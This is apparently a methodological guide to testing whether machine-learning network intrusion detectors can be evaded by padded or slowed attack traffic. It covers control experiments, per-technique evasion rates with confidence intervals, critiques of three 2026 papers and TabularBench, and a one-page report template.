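Evaluators who try several methods must also choose how to combine the results. If padding evades the model in 30% of attacks and slower timing also does so in 30%, an attacker who could pick the better method each time would succeed in 30% to 60%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends scoring each example by the attack that works best on it. This suits a worst-case test, but an attacker who can't see the model's verdicts can't tell which method works best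 on each example, so evaluators should also report each method separately.

### Four controls

| Control | What the evaluator runs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified attack | The base attack, in the same period and with the same feature software | Drift or test faults that look like evasion |
| Random changes | Changes of equal size in random directions | A model that is sensitive to almost any change |
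| Modified benign traffic | The same padding and delays on harmless traffic | A model that treats the modification itself as a sign of attack |
| Fixed false-positive rate | Every model at a threshold that gives the same rate on benign traffic | A model that resists evasion only by raising more alarms |

Nassiri and colleagues used random changes as a control and reported the difference in success rate between these and the optimised attack. They tested XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples. For one of these, TabICL, the optimised attack beat random changes on CICIDS2017 by 35.1 percentage points at the smallest size limit but by only 0.6 points at the largest. With XGBoost on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, the optimised attack succeeded 64.7% of the time at the largest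 limit, compared with 26.1% for random changes.

More attempts also raise the chance of evasion. If a random change evades the model 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The evaluator should therefore make as many attempts with random changes as with the search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying at least 10,000 random changes per example and checking that they succeed less often than a white-box attack. If they succeed at least as often, the white-box search is probably faulty.

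Testing on modified benign traffic is especially important for models trained on adversarial examples. Alatawi trained the defended models to sort records into normal, attack and adversarial, but made all the adversarial examples from attacks. The models could therefore have learned to recognise traces of modification, which harmless traffic may share if software pads it or a slow connection delays it. The evaluator should apply the changes designed for attacks to benign traffic and count the false alarms. *Extending XReason* reports that 13.41% of records classed as normal were reclassified as attacks, but this followed adversarial changes aimed at those records, so the figure does not measure this false-alarm rate.

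The evaluator fixes the false-positive rate by choosing a threshold on unmodified benign traffic and keeping it unchanged during the test. One model might miss 40% of valid modified attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while another misses 10% at a rate of 5%. The second raises 50 times as many false alarms and may be no more robust than the first would be at a lower threshold.

Some defences add a separate detector for adversarial examples, so an attack has to fool the model and get past the detector. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) uses "undetected rate" for the share of attacks that do both, and plots it against the detector's false-positive rate. The detector in *Extending XReason* caught 1,731 of the 2,821 examples that fooled the model. It missed the other 1,090, for an undetected rate of 12.3% of all records.

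### Attacks designed against a defence

Ordinary attack methods target a model's weaknesses without accounting for any defence around it. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with two layers. A group of classifiers checks each record first. If they classify it as benign, it passes to an autoencoder that, like Kitsune, reconstructs it and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error L(x) exceeds a threshold β.

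An attack on the first layer alone lowers only the malicious score s(x). To defeat both layers, the attacker could instead minimise:

s(x′) + λ·max(0, L(x′) − β)

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises records that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Soltani and colleagues tested their defence with FGSM and a generative adversarial network, but did not design either attack to keep the reconstruction error low. Their results therefore do not cover an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

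A defence can also work by exploiting traits common in examples from standard attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues, discusses a defence that adds noise to an input and measures how the model's predictions change. Carlini-Wagner examples lie very close to the decision boundary, so noise easily pushes them back across it. An attacker who knows this can look for examples that are as stable under noise as ordinary inputs but don't make the model unusually confident.

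*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) notes that a defence called Sabre was evaluated without an attack designed against Sabre, random noise, or tests that removed parts of the defence to see which ones mattered. The model was also more accurate against 100 steps of PGD than against the single step of FGSM. This suggests a faulty test, because a repeated search should not do worse than one step. Running several nearly identical attacks would not have revealed the fault, but methods that need no gradients might have.

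If the attacker in the threat model would not know about the defence, the evaluator can separately report results for an attack designed against that defence as a worst case.

### Results by technique

The 950 attacks in the example could consist of four ATT&CK techniques:

| Technique | Detected before | Missed after | Valid | Valid and missed | Evasion rate among valid attacks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
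| Network Denial of Service (T1498) | 400 | 250 | 30 | 0 | 0% (0–11%) |
| Password Guessing (T1110.001) | 300 | 80 | 90 | 45 | 50% (40–60%) |
| Active Scanning (T1595) | 200 | 45 | 60 | 15 | 25% (16–37%) |
| Password Spraying (T1110.003) | 50 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 100% (84–100%) |
| All | 950 | 400 | 200 | 80 | 40% (33–47%) |

Every valid password-spraying attack evaded the model, which the overall evasion rate of 40% does not show. An attacker who discovered this would use password spraying. The overall rate also depends on how many examples of each technique the evaluator made. Adding 200 valid floods that the model detected would halve the rate to 20%, even though password spraying would still work every time. None of the 250 denial-of-service floods that the model missed was valid, but before the validity checks they had made denial of service look like the main problem.

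A measured evasion rate of zero also needs an interval. If the true evasion rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in 30 trials is (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so a true rate of nearly 10% is still compatible with no misses. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the evaluator would need about 300 valid attacks without a miss to bring it down to 1%. The table uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, which allow for error in both directions and give a slightly higher limit of 11%.

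These calculations overstate the evidence if the examples are copies of one another. Thirty floods might be ten variants of each of three recordings. If variants of the same recording always got the same verdict, the evaluator would have only three trials, and the upper limit would be 63%. The report should give the number of recordings as well as the number of examples, and the evaluator should calculate the interval from groups of related examples.

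Combining several measures into one index creates the same problem as averaging across techniques. Alatawi's Robustness Index adds balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of benign traffic classified correctly) to the average F1 score across classes, subtracts the attack success rate, adds 1 and divides by 3. On Alatawi's test data, a detector that flagged every record as malicious would score about 0.58 out of 1, because no attack could evade it. Alatawi reports the index with its components and says the index alone does not prove robustness.

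### Missed flows and missed intrusions

Most published tests score flows one at a time, but an intrusion may produce dozens of flows, and a single alarm can expose it. Take ten intrusions of 20 flows each, and a model that misses 180 of the 200 flows. The flow-level miss rate is 90%, but the number of intrusions that escape depends on where the 20 detections fall:

| Distribution of the 20 detected flows | Intrusions missed completely |
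|---|---|
| Two in each intrusion | 0 of 10 |
| Independent chance of detection for every flow | About 1 of 10 on average |
| All in one intrusion | 9 of 10 |

The middle row comes from 0.9^20, which is about 12%. This calculation assumes that misses are independent across flows, which is unlikely when the same program sends every flow with the same padding and timing. A modification that hides one flow will often hide the rest, so the evaluator has to count intrusions directly.

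The evaluator also has to decide what counts as detecting an intrusion. Counting a single alarm as detection may be too generous. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per flow, a computer with 1,000 independent benign flows a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm that day, so an analyst might ignore a single alarm from a real intrusion. A stricter rule could require three alarms from the same computer within an hour. The evaluator should apply the chosen rule to benign activity too, and record how early in the attack the alarms satisfy it.

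*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that real intrusions are sequences of behaviour over time and suggests testing models on attack chains, although its own experiment scored flows separately.

### How three 2026 papers limit their claims

Raj and colleagues compared a random forest with two neural networks on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of benign traffic and 11 kinds of attack. Under the weakest FGSM attack, the random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%, while the network they call a CNN was still 95.5% accurate. They recommend CNNs for production use.

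The accuracy figures cover all 12 classes, so they are not evasion rates. A port scan labelled as another kind of scan counts as an error, even though it would still raise an alarm. Most attacks probably did evade the random forest. Its average F1 score was 0.116, and labelling every record benign would give 0.114, since 26.9% of the test set was benign.

The random forest's collapse may have more to do with the data than with the type of model. The features included flow identifiers and timestamps, which could have revealed when the dataset's creators ran each attack. A model that relied on them would do extremely well on the original records and fail after a small change. This may be another case of shortcut learning.

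Raj and colleagues report counts with their results by class, which is good practice, but no confidence intervals. ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on a local network, had one test record. They say all three models performed poorly on it, citing F1 scores of 0.041 and 0.095 for the neural networks. An F1 score above zero requires at least one correct detection, so both networks identified the single record, a detection rate of 100% from a sample of one. Their low scores came from false alarms, about 47 for the first network and 19 for the second.

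In their limitations section, they acknowledge that they used one dataset and tested no defences, and that FGSM and PGD "will still result in broken network packet samples". These limitations are hard to reconcile with their recommendation for production systems. A simpler problem with the recommendation is that their CNN has six fully connected layers and no convolutional layers, so the results provide no evidence about CNNs as usually defined.

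Nassiri and colleagues match their claims to their evidence more closely. They removed seven features from CICIDS2017 because each could on its own separate attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly, and they deleted the 41% of N-BaIoT records that were duplicates. They ran every test five times. They state that their attack could change every feature, that the largest changes may be unrealistic, and that their method is a simplified version of a stronger published attack.

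Their "evasion rate" is the share of records the model first classified correctly whose verdict changed after modification. Half the records in each test were benign, so the rate combines missed attacks with false alarms. Reporting the two separately would show how much of XGBoost's 64.7% was evasion.

Soltani and colleagues make broader claims with fewer controls. They report that their defence increases resilience to adversarial attacks, and they tested it with parts removed. On NSL-KDD, the detection rate was 72.42% for the group of classifiers alone, 77.80% with the autoencoder and 92.99% with adversarial training as well. But they used the same two attack methods for training and testing. They also describe training on one method and testing on the other, but do not identify any such results in their tables.

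Soltani and colleagues also give no false-positive rate, although their other figures suggest it was high. On unmodified UNSW-NB15 data, they report a detection rate of about 99.97% and an accuracy of 77.71%. If both figures describe the same version of the system, it missed almost no attacks, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. There would be about 18,300 of these among the 82,332 test records, and the false-positive rate would be well above 22%. They acknowledge that an undefended k-nearest-neighbours model had a better F1 score on this dataset in every condition. The improvement in detection may therefore have come partly from flagging more traffic overall, including benign traffic.

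One system's F1 score on NSL-KDD rose from 84.23% on unmodified data to 89.22% under FGSM. When an attack raises the defender's score, either the attack is weak or it was scored on a different mix of records from the unmodified data.

### TabularBench as a shared benchmark

Studies would be easier to compare if they used the same data, attack and scoring rule. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides these for five tasks, with a public leaderboard and more than 200 model evaluations. One task is botnet detection, using traffic from the Czech university CTU. The attacker can change 432 of the 756 features, subject to 360 constraints, such as not reducing the number of connections. The attack combines a gradient method with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best candidates.

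These are the botnet results for five neural networks with ordinary training:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| TabNet | 96.0% | 0.0% |

All five looked similar before the attack. Simonetto and colleagues also found that, for models with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignored the constraints did not predict resistance to attacks that obeyed them.

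TabularBench attacks only correctly classified examples of the class of interest, such as botnet traffic, and counts an invalid example as a failed attack. Under that rule, 870 of the 1,000 attacks in the worked example would count as detected, if the 50 original misses count as errors. The evaluator could correctly report either 87% accuracy under attack or a 40% evasion rate among valid examples. High accuracy under attack could mean that the model is robust or that the attack rarely produced valid examples.

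The benchmark covers feature-space changes of limited size and has only two classes per task, so it cannot give results by technique. The choice of attack also matters. On the benchmark's malware task, models with ordinary training kept an accuracy of 93% to 97%, but Dyrmishi and colleagues' ordinarily trained model, tested on data from the same source, fell to 76.3% against an attack that altered real programs. The comparison is rough because the models differed.

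TabAttackBench, a later benchmark from a different group (He and colleagues), does not replace TabularBench for this purpose. It uses 11 datasets, none of them network traffic. It includes random noise as a baseline and measures how noticeable the changes are by their size, the number of features affected and how unusual the resulting records look. These measures cannot establish that a flow could exist. A shared benchmark for intrusion detection would need packet captures, technique labels and a test of harm for each attack.

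### A one-page report

This template uses the worked example, with invented details for the model, attacker and controls. An attack here is one complete run, which may contain many flows. Most readers will repeat only the conclusion, so it should name the attacker and include the worst result.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Flow classifier, version 3.2, with no separate defence against adversarial examples |
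| Threshold | Fixed before the test at 0.1% false positives, using 100,000 later benign flows from the same network |
| Attacker | Controls one office computer, guesses some features, trains a surrogate on its own recordings and public data, sees no verdicts |
| Base attacks | 1,000 runs from 120 separate recordings in an isolated network |
| Labels | ATT&CK v20 and ATLAS 2026.07; two people labelled each attack |
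| Modifications | Padding and slower timing; one version per attack, chosen on the surrogate; 48-hour limit |
| Rule for a miss | No flow in the run raises an alarm |
| Detected before modification | 950 of 1,000 |
| Missed after modification | 400 of 950 (42.1%) |
| Valid after modification | 200 of 950; the largest group of failures was 370 floods that no longer disrupted the server |
| Valid and missed | 80, or 8.4% of attempts and 40% of valid attacks |
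| By technique, missed/valid | Denial of service 0/30; password guessing 45/90; scanning 15/60; password spraying 20/20 |
| Uncertainty | Intervals as in the table by technique; wider if runs from the same recording behave alike |
| Flow-level result | 10,800 of 12,000 flows in the valid runs missed (90%) |
| Random changes of equal size | 24 of 200 valid attacks missed (12%) |
| Modified benign traffic | 0.4% false positives, compared with 0.1% before modification |
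| Not tested | Guessing through web pages or from several computers; attackers who can see verdicts |
| Conclusion | Against this attacker, the model missed 80 of 200 valid modified attacks, including all 20 that used password spraying |
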